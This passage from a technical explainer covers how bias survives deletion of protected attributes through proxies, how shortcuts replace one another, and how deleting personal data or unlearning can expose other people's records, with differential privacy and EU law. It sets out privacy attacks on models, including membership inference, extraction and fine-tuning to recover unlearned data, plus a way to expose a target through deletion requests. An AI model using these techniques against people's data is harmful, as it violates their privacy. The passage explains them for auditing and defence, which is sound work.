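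The choice of test prompts can also hide a gap. Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models about quotations from authors who were equally famous but differed in race and gender. Fame is a correlated feature that could otherwise have explained the result, but accuracy still differed widely between groups. Models also sometimes left out an author they could identify, which a test with only direct questions would have missed. For example, GPT-5.1 named Alice Walker when asked directly who wrote a passage, but omitted her name when the prompt did not ask for it.

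Attribution has had some success with other biases in language model data. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) used it to find preference data that favoured long or flattering answers. It worked better with a validation set chosen to expose the bias, such as concise answers, than with the full set. Pairs of prompts that differ only in the group should help with group gaps for the same reason. *f-INE* (2025) adds 50 slanted instructions about a public figure to a clean dataset, so researchers know which examples should rank highest. They don't know this when a model learns a group gap from millions of ordinary documents.

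### What remains after deleting the protected attribute

Suppose that a company trains a model on past assessment scores that were biased by group:

past score = skill + 0.5 × group

Group is +1 or −1, the two groups are the same size, and skill is unrelated to group. Two people from different groups with equal skill therefore have scores 1.0 apart. The company also knows each person's postcode, expressed as a number with mean 0 and variance 1. This number has a correlation of 0.8 with group and is unrelated to skill.

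With skill, group and postcode available, linear regression gives postcode a weight of zero. If the company drops group, postcode becomes the best available substitute, with a weight of

0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4

The average postcode value is 0.8 in one group and −0.8 in the other, a difference of 1.6. The new gap is 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64, so dropping the attribute removed only 36% of the bias. In this example, the share of the bias that remains is the square of the correlation. With several proxies, the remaining share is the proportion of the variation in group membership that they can jointly predict (*R*²).

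Now add shopping history, which has a correlation of 0.6 with group and is related to postcode only through group.

| Features used besides skill | Weight of postcode | Weight of shopping history | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group, postcode and shopping history | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Postcode | 0.40 | – | 0.64 |
| Postcode and shopping history | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| Shopping history | – | 0.30 | 0.36 |

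Deleting postcode more than doubles the weight of shopping history. The company could keep deleting columns, but each one may also contain legitimate information.

Correcting the labels removes the gap from the training data. If the company subtracts 0.5 × group from every past score, skill is all that is left to predict, and both proxies get a weight of zero even though they are still in the data. To do this, the company must know each person's group and have good reason to believe that the difference of 1.0 is bias and not a real difference in performance.

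Alternatively, the company could keep group in the data during training and then enter the same value, 0, for everyone when making predictions. The group column absorbs the bias during training, so the model doesn't learn it through postcode. Zhang, Sang and Wang (2023), in *Fair Visual Recognition via Intervention with Proxy Features*, tried something similar with photographs. They attached an artificial signal of the person's gender during training and replaced it with a neutral value afterwards. For recognising blond hair, their measure of bias fell from 40.8 to 10.1 and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 91.5%. For judging attractiveness, bias fell only from 26.1 to 24.1, because the model largely ignored the artificial signal and continued to use the picture itself. They then developed a version that trains the model to rely on the signal.

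### Proxy use inside a model

A feature that reveals someone's group is not necessarily a problem, because the model may not use it as a proxy for the group. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a shop that can infer from purchases which customers are pregnant. The shop uses a proxy for pregnancy if it advertises baby products to people who bought prenatal vitamins and scent-free lotion, but not if it chooses customers by a combination of purchases unrelated to pregnancy, even though the same data would allow the inference.

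A shop could also hide the proxy by showing the adverts to some people who are not pregnant and rarely look at adverts. The overall correlation between pregnancy and seeing an advert would then disappear. To catch this case, Datta and colleagues look inside the model for an intermediate result, *X*, that meets two conditions. It must be associated with the protected attribute, *Z*, and it must influence the decision. They define association as

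association = 1 − [*H*(*X* given *Z*) + *H*(*Z* given *X*)] / *H*(*X*, *Z*)

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The association is 1 if *X* and *Z* determine each other and 0 if they are independent. Influence is the probability that the decision changes when *X* is replaced with its value for another randomly chosen person. If 10% of customers bought both products and this alone determines who sees the advert, the influence is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

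Their algorithm checks every part of a decision tree or similar model and reports those that exceed chosen thresholds for both quantities. A person then decides whether each use is acceptable. For example, in a model that predicted students' grades, little time spent studying was a proxy for alcohol use, but study time is plainly relevant to grades. If the person rejects a use, the algorithm replaces that part, or a smaller part nearby, with a constant, choosing the replacement that reduces accuracy the least.

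The researchers tested this on an income model that was not supposed to use marital status. They had left that column out of the data, but the model used relationship status, which contains nearly the same information. When they removed relationship status too and retrained, the new model used a combination of three other columns as a proxy: age of 31 or under, a particular sex, and a capital loss of at most $1,882.50. The targeted repair left most of the decision tree unchanged, whereas deleting all three columns could have damaged the model.

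The guarantee covers only proxies above the thresholds, so it can leave out many weak ones whose combined influence is strong. The method also needs the protected attribute in its validation data, and it suits models whose parts can be listed. In a language model, developers could apply the same two conditions to an internal direction by testing whether it predicts the group and whether swapping its value between prompts changes the answer.

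### When removing a feature makes things worse

Some features that look spurious are necessary for determining the correct answer. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes features by two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that changing the feature would change the correct answer. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding it would produce that answer. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, so a model should ignore it. The word "not" scores high on necessity but low on sufficiency, since its effect depends on the rest of the sentence.

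Necessary features combine with others to produce meanings that neither has alone, as "not" does with "good". Joshi and colleagues removed features from a language model's representations by repeatedly projecting out the directions that a linear probe can use to find them. Removing a meaningless punctuation mark barely affected performance. Word overlap between two sentences is misleading but needed to compare them, and removing it greatly reduced accuracy on the examples that the repair should have helped.

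Models sometimes need group attributes to produce correct output. A translation model, for example, needs to know a doctor's gender to choose the right pronoun, but should not guess it from the profession. Erasing gender information would stop the model from guessing, but would also stop it from translating correctly when the context gives the gender. Adding training examples in which the context makes the doctor's gender clear would address the guessing directly.

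A probe that still finds gender after a repair doesn't prove that the repair failed, because the model may need that information for other purposes. After three kinds of debiasing, Joshi's team could still extract word overlap at least as easily as before on one of their two measures, because the model needed it for composites. One of the debiasing methods made the punctuation mark much harder to extract, but the other two didn't.

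Removing features can also increase a model's reliance on a spurious one. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, prove this for linear regression. When one projects out some of the core features (those the model ought to use) and fits the regression again, the weight of a spurious feature changes from γ to

γ′ = γ + (*r*ₛ · *r*ₒ) / (*r*ₛ · *r*ₛ)

Here *r*ₛ is the part of the spurious feature that the remaining core features can't explain, and *r*ₒ is the corresponding part of what the removed features contributed. The weight rises if the two are positively correlated. In the postcode example, group is the removed feature, and the same algebra gives a weight of 0 + (0.5 × 0.8) / 1 = 0.4.

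In a set of bird photographs where about 95% of waterbirds appear against water, projecting out the features that identify a waterbird therefore makes the model depend more on the background. Zhu and colleagues do this deliberately. They use the resulting model's mistakes to help find the few birds on unusual backgrounds, then use those photographs to train a better model. Developers who project out a "gender direction" that overlaps with job skills could cause the same effect by accident. However, the proposition assumes the model is retrained, because otherwise the other weights don't change.

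### Shortcuts that replace one another

The clearest experiment on substitution is in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, where Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) trained image models to tell city cars from country cars. The background matched the type of car in 95% of training pictures, and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, also matched it in 95%. The table gives accuracy on pictures with the same mixture, followed by the drop in percentage points when the background, the object or both don't match the car.

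| Training method | Accuracy | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.8% | 14.6 | 11.3 | 68.5 |
| Corrected for background | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Corrected for object | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Corrected for both | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Separate output layers | 96.7% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

The corrections in the middle rows use group DRO, which gives more weight to groups with high loss. Correcting for the background more than doubled the accuracy drop from misleading objects. But accuracy improved by about ten points on the hardest pictures, where the background and the object are both misleading, so a developer who looked only at this worst group would have considered the repair a success.

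Guessing the shortcuts from the model's early mistakes didn't solve the problem. The model learned the background first and relied more on the object in its second pass through the data. A method that used the mistakes from the first pass made the model rely less on the background but more on the object. Applying the same method after the second pass had the opposite effect.

The last row is the researchers' own method. It creates altered pictures for each known shortcut, trains a separate output layer on each kind, and combines these layers according to the picture. It doesn't need labels for individual pictures, but someone has to know which shortcuts exist. That is a serious limitation for social bias, where the next proxy may be a combination of features nobody has thought of. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of language models, still listed how several shortcuts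 interact as a question for future research.

### Using protected attributes to look for bias

The best argument for collecting protected attributes is that developers can't calculate a gap between groups without knowing who belongs to which group. Developers also need the attributes to correct labels by group or to check for proxies. The attribute need not be an input when the model makes decisions, and it is often enough to have it for a small validation set, as with D3M and FairIF.

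Records of ethnicity, religion or health can leak or be used for other purposes, and people may have good reasons not to disclose them. Crude categories can also conceal differences within a group. Guessing these attributes avoids asking but introduces errors. If 10% of the guesses are wrong in each of two equal groups, and the errors are unrelated to the decisions, a real gap of 10 points will look like 8. Guesses from postcodes are worse because their errors are not random, and they misclassify people who live in areas where their group is rare. A reasonable compromise is to collect the attributes voluntarily from a limited sample, store them separately, and give access only to the people who test for bias.

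EU law takes a similar approach. Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to discrimination, and to take suitable measures against them. Data protection law generally prohibits processing special categories of data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation but not sex or age. As originally adopted, Article 10(5) allows an exception where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in a high-risk system. The exception applies only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. The provider must also protect the data, restrict and document access, not share them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

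The Digital Omnibus amended the Act in 2026. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it, with conditions, to other AI systems and models and to the organisations that use them. It also replaced "strictly necessary" with "necessary" for high-risk systems. That change was controversial, so developers should check the final wording before relying on the exception. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

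### Testing for substitutes

After a repair, developers can train a separate model to predict the group from the remaining features. This model should be flexible enough to find combinations of features, because weak clues add up. If 20 features each have a correlation of only 0.3 with group and are related to one another only through group, together they predict about 66% of its variation, slightly more than the postcode, which has a correlation of 0.8. In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) suspected that models for diagnosing skin cancer may combine weak clues in a similar way. None of seven visible artefacts, such as rulers and ink marks, had a strong correlation with the diagnosis, yet in earlier work models performed well even when a black box covered the lesion and at least 70% of the image. They thought subtle differences in equipment were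 an even more likely explanation.

A successful prediction shows only that a substitute is available. To find out whether the model uses it, developers can replace each person's suspected features with someone else's and count how many decisions change, as Datta's team does with intermediate results.

They should also measure gaps between intersecting subgroups. In this invented example, the selection rate is 50% for men, for women and for each ethnic group, but within each of these groups, the rates for subgroups differ by 20 points.

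| | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic group A | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Ethnic group B | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Small subgroups make this difficult. Four attributes with three values each give 81 subgroups, so a test set of 1,000 people has about 12 in each. The standard error of a 50% selection rate is then about 14 percentage points, so some subgroups will show large gaps by chance. Chang and colleagues therefore search for subgroups on one part of the data and check them on another. In about half of their tests, combinations of attributes revealed larger disparities in feature importance than single attributes did.

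Finally, developers should vary suspected proxies in combination as well as separately. In the car pictures of Li, Evtimov and colleagues, a misleading background lowered accuracy by 14.6 points and a misleading object by 11.3, but both together lowered it by 68.5, far more than the 25.9 points the separate drops add up to. For a model that screens CVs, developers could change the applicant's name, postcode and school separately and then in every combination, while keeping qualifications and experience the same. The changes have to be realistic, because an odd combination could affect the answer for reasons unrelated to the applicant's demographic group. Joshi's team, for example, tested a language model on pairs of sentences that shared many words but where one sentence did not follow from the other. The model judged 93.6% of ordinary pairs correctly, but only 56.2% of specially constructed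 pairs, which also contained unfamiliar grammar.

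## Removing personal data without exposing other people's

A model retrained without one person's data may begin to reveal somebody else's, just as a model can use postcodes in place of a deleted ethnicity column. The newly exposed person has usually not complained, so developers who check only the original leak will miss the new one.

### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of the subject, define memorisation as a record's influence on the model's prediction for that same record:

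memorisation of *i* = average performance on *i* after training with it − average performance on *i* after training without it

Suppose models trained on a patient's record complete her diagnosis correctly 90% of the time, and models trained without it do so 15% of the time. Memorisation is the difference, 75 percentage points. Anyone could infer the other 15% from other patients' records. Measuring memorisation this way takes many training runs. Influence functions can estimate it with less computation, but Usynin and colleagues prefer retraining when there is enough computing power.

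Extraction means recovering training data from a model. Researchers send the model many prompts and search its answers for strings that occur in the training set. Finding such a string proves that the data can leak. If they find none, other prompts might still reveal the data.

In membership inference, an attacker guesses whether a record was in the training set. A correct guess can do harm even if the attacker learns nothing else. For example, if a clinic trained a model only on patients with HIV, knowing that someone's record was used reveals their diagnosis. In the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), the attacker trains many models, some with the record and some without it, and measures each model's confidence on the record. The attacker then fits a bell curve to each group and checks which curve better matches the confidence of the model under attack. Researchers often report the share of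 training records the attack identifies while wrongly flagging very few others, because average accuracy can hide a handful of badly exposed people.

The three measures can disagree. A phone number on ten web pages is easy to extract, yet each page has a memorisation score near zero because the model could still learn the number from the other nine. An image classifier outputs only labels, so nobody can extract a training picture from its answers, but membership inference may still work. Membership inference often fails on language models. In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that one such test scored 0.436 on a model trained on private emails and 0.424 after unlearning. Guessing would score 0.5, so the test could not have shown whether the unlearning had worked.

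### Why one record's risk depends on the others

Unusual records are the most likely to be at risk. Usynin and colleagues describe Vitaly Feldman's theory that a model has to memorise rare examples to do well on other rare cases, because it has too few to learn a general pattern. But whether a record is unusual depends on what else is in the training set.

The earlier formula for redundant examples, 1 − e^(−*s*), can also represent a model's confidence about a record. Suppose the record itself adds 1 to the support *s*, and a few similar records together add 2.

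| Training data | Confidence with the record | Confidence without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar records included | 95% | 86% | 9 points |
| Similar records removed | 63% | 0% | 63 points |

Similar records in the training set hide whether a particular record is also there, because the model is confident about that record either way. Once the similar records are removed, an attacker can easily tell whether the model was trained on it.

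In this example, however, the model's confidence about the record falls from 95% to 63%, which should make the record harder to extract. Masking can therefore explain why deletion helps membership inference, but not why extraction would rise. Competition between records is one plausible explanation for the rise. If a chatbot always outputs the most likely continuation, deleting one person's address may cause a prompt that used to produce it to produce the second most likely address instead.

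### The onion effect in image classifiers

Carlini, Papernot and colleagues showed in *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022) that removing the most exposed records can expose others that had been safer. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of 50,000 small labelled pictures each. For CIFAR-10, they trained 200,000 models on random halves of the data and measured how often LiRA correctly guessed whether each picture was in a model's training data. They then removed the 5,000 most exposed pictures, trained new models on the rest and ran the attack again.

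The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 when the attack wrongly flags one in 10,000 pictures that were not in the training set.

| Pictures under attack | Share of training pictures identified |
|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 1.5% |
| The 45,000 less exposed, before the removal | 0.1% |
| The same 45,000, after removal and retraining | 0.6% |

The removal cut the attack's success by a factor of only about 2.5, because the remaining pictures became six times as easy to identify. If each picture's risk did not depend on the other pictures, the removal would have cut the attack's success by a factor of 15.

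Carlini and colleagues tested four other explanations and rejected all of them.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the risk scores | Score every picture again with a separate set of models | 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed pictures were the same |
| A smaller training set | Remove 5,000 random pictures, or the 5,000 safest | The attack worked about as well as before |
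| Spare capacity to memorise new pictures | Fill the gap with 5,000 unrelated, randomly labelled pictures | The remaining pictures stayed exposed |
| Duplicate pictures | Remove 5,275 duplicates first | The effect remained |

Removing the pictures 100 at a time, with a new attack after each step, also made almost no difference.

To find the cause, they estimated how much removing each picture would help an attack on a particular target. This influence score is like those used to trace harmful answers, but it measures the effect on somebody else's privacy risk. They chose ten targets from the newly exposed layer and measured the attack's advantage, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. Removing all 5,000 pictures had raised the average advantage from 0.42 to 0.80. Removing the 25 most influential pictures for each target produced more than half of that rise. For ten random targets,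 the same procedure raised the advantage by 0.08.

A few similar pictures therefore provide most of the masking, which explains why unrelated pictures gave no protection. Someone who wants to expose a particular person could exploit this by arranging deletion requests for the records that mask that person. Even pictures with almost no initial risk became somewhat exposed when Carlini and colleagues removed the right neighbours. A privacy audit is therefore valid only for the exact dataset used to train the model it tested.

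### Email addresses in language models

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, looked for similar effects in text. They inserted email addresses from the energy company Enron's archive into Wikipedia articles, using each address once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on these articles. They then gave the model 25,000 short prompts taken from random web pages and searched its answers for addresses from the training data.

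#### Addresses that surface later

Borkar and colleagues tested the model after every 10% of training. Some addresses from earlier training text, which the prompts had not revealed at first, became extractable after the model trained on other text. The team calls this assisted memorisation, and it accounted for up to a third of the memorisation they observed.

To test whether these addresses would have surfaced whatever the model trained on next, the researchers took four of them and repeated the intervening training seven times for each, with fresh text. The address surfaced in only 35.7% of the repeats. They then removed from the intervening text every passage that shared a name with any of the 177 addresses that had surfaced late, and when they retrained the model, all but 10 of those addresses stayed hidden.

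That result looks slightly better than it is. If the four addresses were typical, any fresh text would have left about 63 of the 177 extractable, so the fair comparison is between 63 and 10. That gap is still large, but removing the same amount of random text would have been a better control.

Shared name fragments also help to predict which addresses will become extractable. If two people in the training data were called John but had different surnames, for example, a simple classifier could usually predict which of their addresses would become extractable. Its most important feature was the number of pairs of adjacent tokens that the address shared with the recent training text. Like the similar pictures in CIFAR-10, these fragments link one person's record to another's, but they help to reveal a record rather than hide it.

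#### Adding and removing people

In a second experiment, the team trained ten models from the same starting point on growing shares of the address pool. The model trained on half the pool revealed 57 addresses, and the model trained on all of it revealed 283. If the risk per address had stayed the same, doubling the number of addresses would have revealed about 114. These figures come from top-*k* sampling, which draws each token at random from the 40 most likely. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, the number of addresses revealed also rose substantially, but not faster than the number trained on.

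Addresses already in the smaller datasets also became more exposed. In 41 of 45 comparisons, a model trained on more addresses revealed more of the original ones, and in the most extreme case it revealed more than seven times as many. The comparisons all involve the same ten models, so they are weaker evidence than 45 independent tests.

Removing some people's addresses from the training data can expose other people's. Borkar and colleagues extracted whatever addresses they could, deleted them from the data, fine-tuned the original model again and repeated the test with the same prompts. The deleted addresses no longer appeared, but new ones did. They needed four rounds before the test produced no new addresses. The newly exposed addresses had been close to the threshold for extraction from the start, since they were already almost as predictable to the first model as those it revealed.

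The test found nothing new after four rounds, but some addresses may have remained. It used greedy decoding, and in other runs top-*k* sampling revealed up to 800 times as many addresses from the same prompts.

#### Controls and limits

To check for ordinary variation between training runs, the team trained five more models on the full data. In all five trials, the models trained after a removal revealed more distinct addresses than these full-data models did. But the full-data models appear to have kept the original data order, whereas a removal changes which examples share a training batch. Training on the full data in several different orders would show how much of the effect comes from this regrouping.

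Removing a random 10% of the addresses also exposed new ones, whereas removing random pictures from CIFAR-10 had made no difference. The email experiment therefore shows that deleting some people's addresses can expose other people's, but not that deleting the most exposed addresses is worse for those people than deleting other addresses.

The researchers also saw email addresses surface late in Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, and in a collection of legal text. The effect was weaker in the smaller GPT-2 models, so it shows no sign of disappearing as models grow, though 8 billion parameters is small by current standards. Email addresses have an unusually regular format, and the researchers did not test home addresses, card numbers or medical histories, which share fewer fragments with one another.

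### What happens without full retraining

Retraining a large model after every removal request is expensive, so many developers would prefer unlearning, which changes the trained model directly. Chen and colleagues tested 19 unlearning methods on a model with 3 billion parameters that they fine-tuned on news articles and personal details from the Enron archive. They applied each method to 20% or 50% of the private records, then tried to recover the details in three ways. The table shows recovery rates for the targeted records in the 20% case. For the first two models, the rates cover all the private records.

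| Model | Direct question | Question with examples | After fine-tuning on 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.5% | 29.9% | 60.6% |
| Retrained without any of the private records | 0.02% | 5.0% | 13.1% |
| Penalty for the old answers (NPO) | 0.5% | 0.2% | 56.8% |
| Disrupted internal activations (RMU) | 0% | 0% | 18.3% |
| Shuffled details, plus practice on ordinary data | 40.7% | 36.1% | 65.1% |

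NPO appears to work very well until an attacker fine-tunes the model. Chen and colleagues call this shallow forgetting. NPO left the model's internal activations almost unchanged until the last few layers, so the information was probably still there for fine-tuning to recover. RMU changed them more deeply and resisted the attack much better, but its score for answering ordinary questions fell from 27 to 8.

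The retrained model is the right baseline for the last column. It was never fine-tuned on the private records, yet the attack extracted 13.1% of them, probably because many company addresses follow a pattern that a model can learn from 50 examples. Incomplete forgetting is the obvious explanation for the remaining 44 or so points of NPO's 56.8%.

Unlearning also affected untargeted records, usually by making the model forget them too. In one variant, the attacker recovered 53.1% of the targeted records and 53.3% of the others. An untargeted record lost more probability if its gradient had a large inner product with the average gradient of the targeted ones, with a correlation of 0.73 for one method and 0.55 for another. Who had emailed whom didn't predict these losses (a correlation of about −0.05), so a developer can't use people's relationships to guess whose data a deletion will affect.

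A privacy repair can also make a model more likely to reveal the details of people outside the request. Shuffling the details raised recovery by direct questions to 38.9% for the untargeted records, compared with 14.5% for all records in the original model. Even when records become safer on average, some individual records may not. In one case, unlearning made the model considerably more likely to produce a particular address.

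### A guarantee that covers everyone

Differential privacy limits the effect of every record in advance, so developers don't have to know which ones are at risk. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) gives the standard definition. Let *M* be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let *D* and *D*′ be datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

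P[*M*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D*′) is in *S*] + δ

A small ε means the trained model would have been almost as likely without the record, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions.

Developers usually protect individual records by changing each training step. They shorten any example's gradient that exceeds a fixed length, so that no record can move the weights very far, and then add enough random noise to obscure any one example's contribution.

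The inequality holds for every dataset, so it limits the onion effect. Removing some people's records leaves a new dataset, and a model retrained on it with the same guarantee has the same bound on each remaining person's risk. That risk may still rise after the removal, but not above the bound.

To see what the bound means for membership inference, let *S* be the set of models for which an attacker would answer "this record was in the training data". Then

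share of members identified ≤ e^ε × share of non-members wrongly flagged + δ

With ε = 2 and one wrong flag per 10,000, the attacker can identify at most about 0.07% of members, plus δ. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the attacker identified 0.6% of members after the removal.

#### Several records about one person

The definition covers one record, but a person may appear in many. Suppose *k* records concern the same woman. Remove them one at a time, which gives a chain of datasets from *D*₀ (all *k* records) to *D*ₖ (none). Each step changes the probability by a factor of at most e^ε. Leaving out δ for simplicity,

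P(*D*₀) ≤ e^ε P(*D*₁) ≤ e^(2ε) P(*D*₂) ≤ … ≤ e^(*k*ε) P(*D*ₖ)

where P(*D*) is the probability that training on *D* gives a result in *S*. The group bound is therefore *k* times ε. With δ included, the allowance grows too, to δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((*k*−1)ε)).

The table shows the largest share of people that an attacker could identify with one wrong flag per 10,000 and δ = 0.

| ε for each record | Person with one record | Person with ten records |
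|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.011% | 0.027% |
| 0.5 | 0.016% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 0.074% | No useful limit |
| 8 | 30% | No useful limit |

A company that advertises ε = 2 per document promises very little to someone who appears in ten documents. It can instead protect everything about a person as one unit, but it must then find all of that person's data, and either add more noise or train on less data.

#### The cost for language models

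*Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) estimates that private language models with ε = 2 are about five years behind ordinary ones. On the ImageNet image dataset, it reports about 90% accuracy for the best ordinary model and 39.2% for a fully private one with ε = 8. Even with that loss of accuracy, the formal guarantee is weak, as the table above shows. The model may leak much less than the guarantee allows, but only attacks on it can indicate how much less.

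The method is more practical for fine-tuning. *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applied it to four models with up to 7 billion parameters. With ε = 2, its way of adjusting the noise during training matched an earlier private method's final result on GPT-2 after 26% of the run. This saves computing time, but it doesn't show that private training now matches ordinary training, because the comparison is with other private methods.

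The gap may not be permanent. *On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation* (2026) proves that, in two idealised language-learning tasks, the (ε, δ) version of differential privacy need not reduce the rate of learning. Real models are much more complicated, and a result about rates doesn't establish how much extra data a developer would need.

Part of the downside of private training also comes from protecting against an attacker who holds the model's weights, when users of most commercial chatbots see only the model's answers. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* calls this mismatch the most important drawback of private training for deployed language models.

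### Deduplication, redaction and repeated audits

Most developers will also need protection that takes fewer resources. Earlier work cited by Borkar and colleagues found that repetition strongly increases memorisation, so deduplication is a good start. But it can make the remaining copy easier to identify by membership inference. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, removing one or two duplicates raised the attack's advantage by an average of 42 percentage points for the five pictures most affected by deduplication. Deduplication is usually still worthwhile for a phone number, where the harm comes from revealing the digits, but less so for a clinic's patient list, where revealing that someone is on the list is itself harmful.

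Redaction replaces names, addresses and similar details with placeholders before training. If it removes every instance of a detail, the model can't learn that detail from the dataset. But filters miss some details, and some tasks, particularly in healthcare, need personal details. The email experiments also give a reason to worry that partial redaction could expose the addresses it misses. A filter that catches 90% of addresses removes most of those competing with the other 10%, which nobody has checked. Developers should test a redacted model for the kinds of detail that the filter tends to miss.

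Developers can find new exposures by repeating audits after every change to the data. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026), in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, argue that developers should validate such tests like any other measuring instrument. In their example, a test has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Applying it to 1,000 training records should produce about one false alarm, so a few real leaks could easily be mistaken for chance results. Developers can validate a test by planting artificial records in the training data and checking whether the test finds them.

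Deduplication, redaction and repeated audits are probably the best available combination for a model trained on web pages, though they don't guarantee privacy. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on patient notes has more reason to use differential privacy, with each patient as the unit of protection, because one leak would do more harm and the private dataset is small enough to group by patient.

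### What European law requires

Under Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can on certain grounds require an organisation to erase their personal data without undue delay. These grounds include withdrawing the consent the organisation relied on, if it has no other legal basis for processing the data. Exceptions include freedom of expression and legal claims. The article does not mention trained models, so whether it applies to their weights depends partly on whether a model itself contains personal data.

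The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, addressed that question in Opinion 28/2024. As Brännvall and colleagues summarise it, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data, directly or through queries, is insignificant for every person concerned. Developers should document their tests, but passing tests against known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks".

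The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for consultation, describe a comparison much like the definition of memorisation, between a version of the data or model that includes a person's records and one that doesn't. If both versions support an inference about the person, it comes from the population at large and does not count against anonymity. If only the first version supports it, the inference relies on the person's own data. The draft expressly gives no guidance on legal duties to erase the original data, so it doesn't establish when a developer has to retrain.

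In another draft, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), the EDPB accepts that developers can't easily delete personal data from a trained model. It suggests measures to take beforehand, including opt-out lists, placeholders and deduplication. Consultation on this draft ran until 30 October 2026, according to the EDPB, and the final text may differ. Privacy World's legal commentary *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) welcomes the board's candour but objects that its requirements don't always account for this technical limit.

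The onion effect matters for the anonymity test because the test covers every individual. A model might pass the test, but a version retrained after a few deletion requests might fail because it exposes the data of someone who made no request. Brännvall and colleagues therefore treat a retrained model as a new release that needs its own assessment.

### What retraining achieves for the person who asked

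Retraining from a checkpoint that predates the deleted record removes the record's influence, so no attack on the new model can recover anything that depended on that record alone. None of the 19 unlearning methods can guarantee as much.

The person's information may still be available from other sources, like the old tennis club newsletter in the earlier example. An attacker may also guess the person's work address from the pattern of colleagues' addresses, as the retrained model in *PrivUn* shows. Retraining doesn't affect copies of the old model, so if the developer has published the weights, anyone who downloaded them can keep using them. Someone with access to both the old and new models may learn more by comparing their answers, because a drop in confidence about a record suggests that it was deleted.

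It makes sense to handle deletion requests in batches and to search for other documents about the same people before retraining. Afterwards, developers should test the remaining records for leaks too, using random sampling as well as greedy decoding, and starting with records that share name fragments or have similar gradients to the deleted ones. They need to plan the order of this work, because they can't compare results with and without a person's data once they have erased it.

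## Repairing the trained model and limiting damage to the rest of it

Developers can't always retrain a model from a checkpoint that predates the bad examples. Retraining for every complaint costs too much, and a company that fine-tunes someone else's model usually doesn't have the original data. Some faults also need fixing before the next model, as with the goblins in GPT-5.5. *AI model disgorgement* (Achille, Kearns and colleagues, 2024) adds that a retrained model may behave differently for reasons unrelated to the deleted data, which can disrupt products built on the old one.

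Developers can then change the trained model directly. This is much faster, but it can damage knowledge they wanted to keep, and the behaviour they removed can return.

### Untraining and unlearning

Researchers use the word "unlearning" for two different aims, as Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*. Let *D* be the training data, *S* the examples that someone wants to remove, and *S*(full) all the examples in *D* that show the same behaviour or concept. The two aims are to match two different retrained models:

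untraining: a model trained on *D* without *S*

unlearning: a model trained on *D* without *S*(full)

They illustrate this with a model that has learned to recognise shapes. Suppose the developers untrain two circles and a star. The model still recognises the two circles because many others remain in the data, but it no longer recognises the star because few other stars remain. If the deleted examples had almost no influence on the model's predictions, untraining should leave the model exactly as it is.

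The two aims also need different tests. Membership inference can help to check untraining, such as whether a patient's record still affects a model. It can't show that a model has lost a dangerous skill, because the model may have learned the skill from other documents. Unlearning is harder to define, since nobody can list every example that teaches a general ability. Triantafillou and colleagues leave such abilities outside their definition.

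### Three ways to change the weights or activations

**Gradient ascent** reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the deleted examples:

new weights = old weights + η × (gradient of the loss on the deleted examples)

The loss has no upper limit, so this eventually ruins the model. Developers therefore usually add a retention term, which keeps the loss low on data whose effects they want to preserve. They then minimise

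loss on retained data − λ × loss on deleted data

where λ sets the strength of the forgetting. A variant called weighted gradient ascent multiplies the loss on each deleted token by *p*^α, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to that token. This concentrates the forgetting on what the model knows best, and the push weakens as *p* falls.

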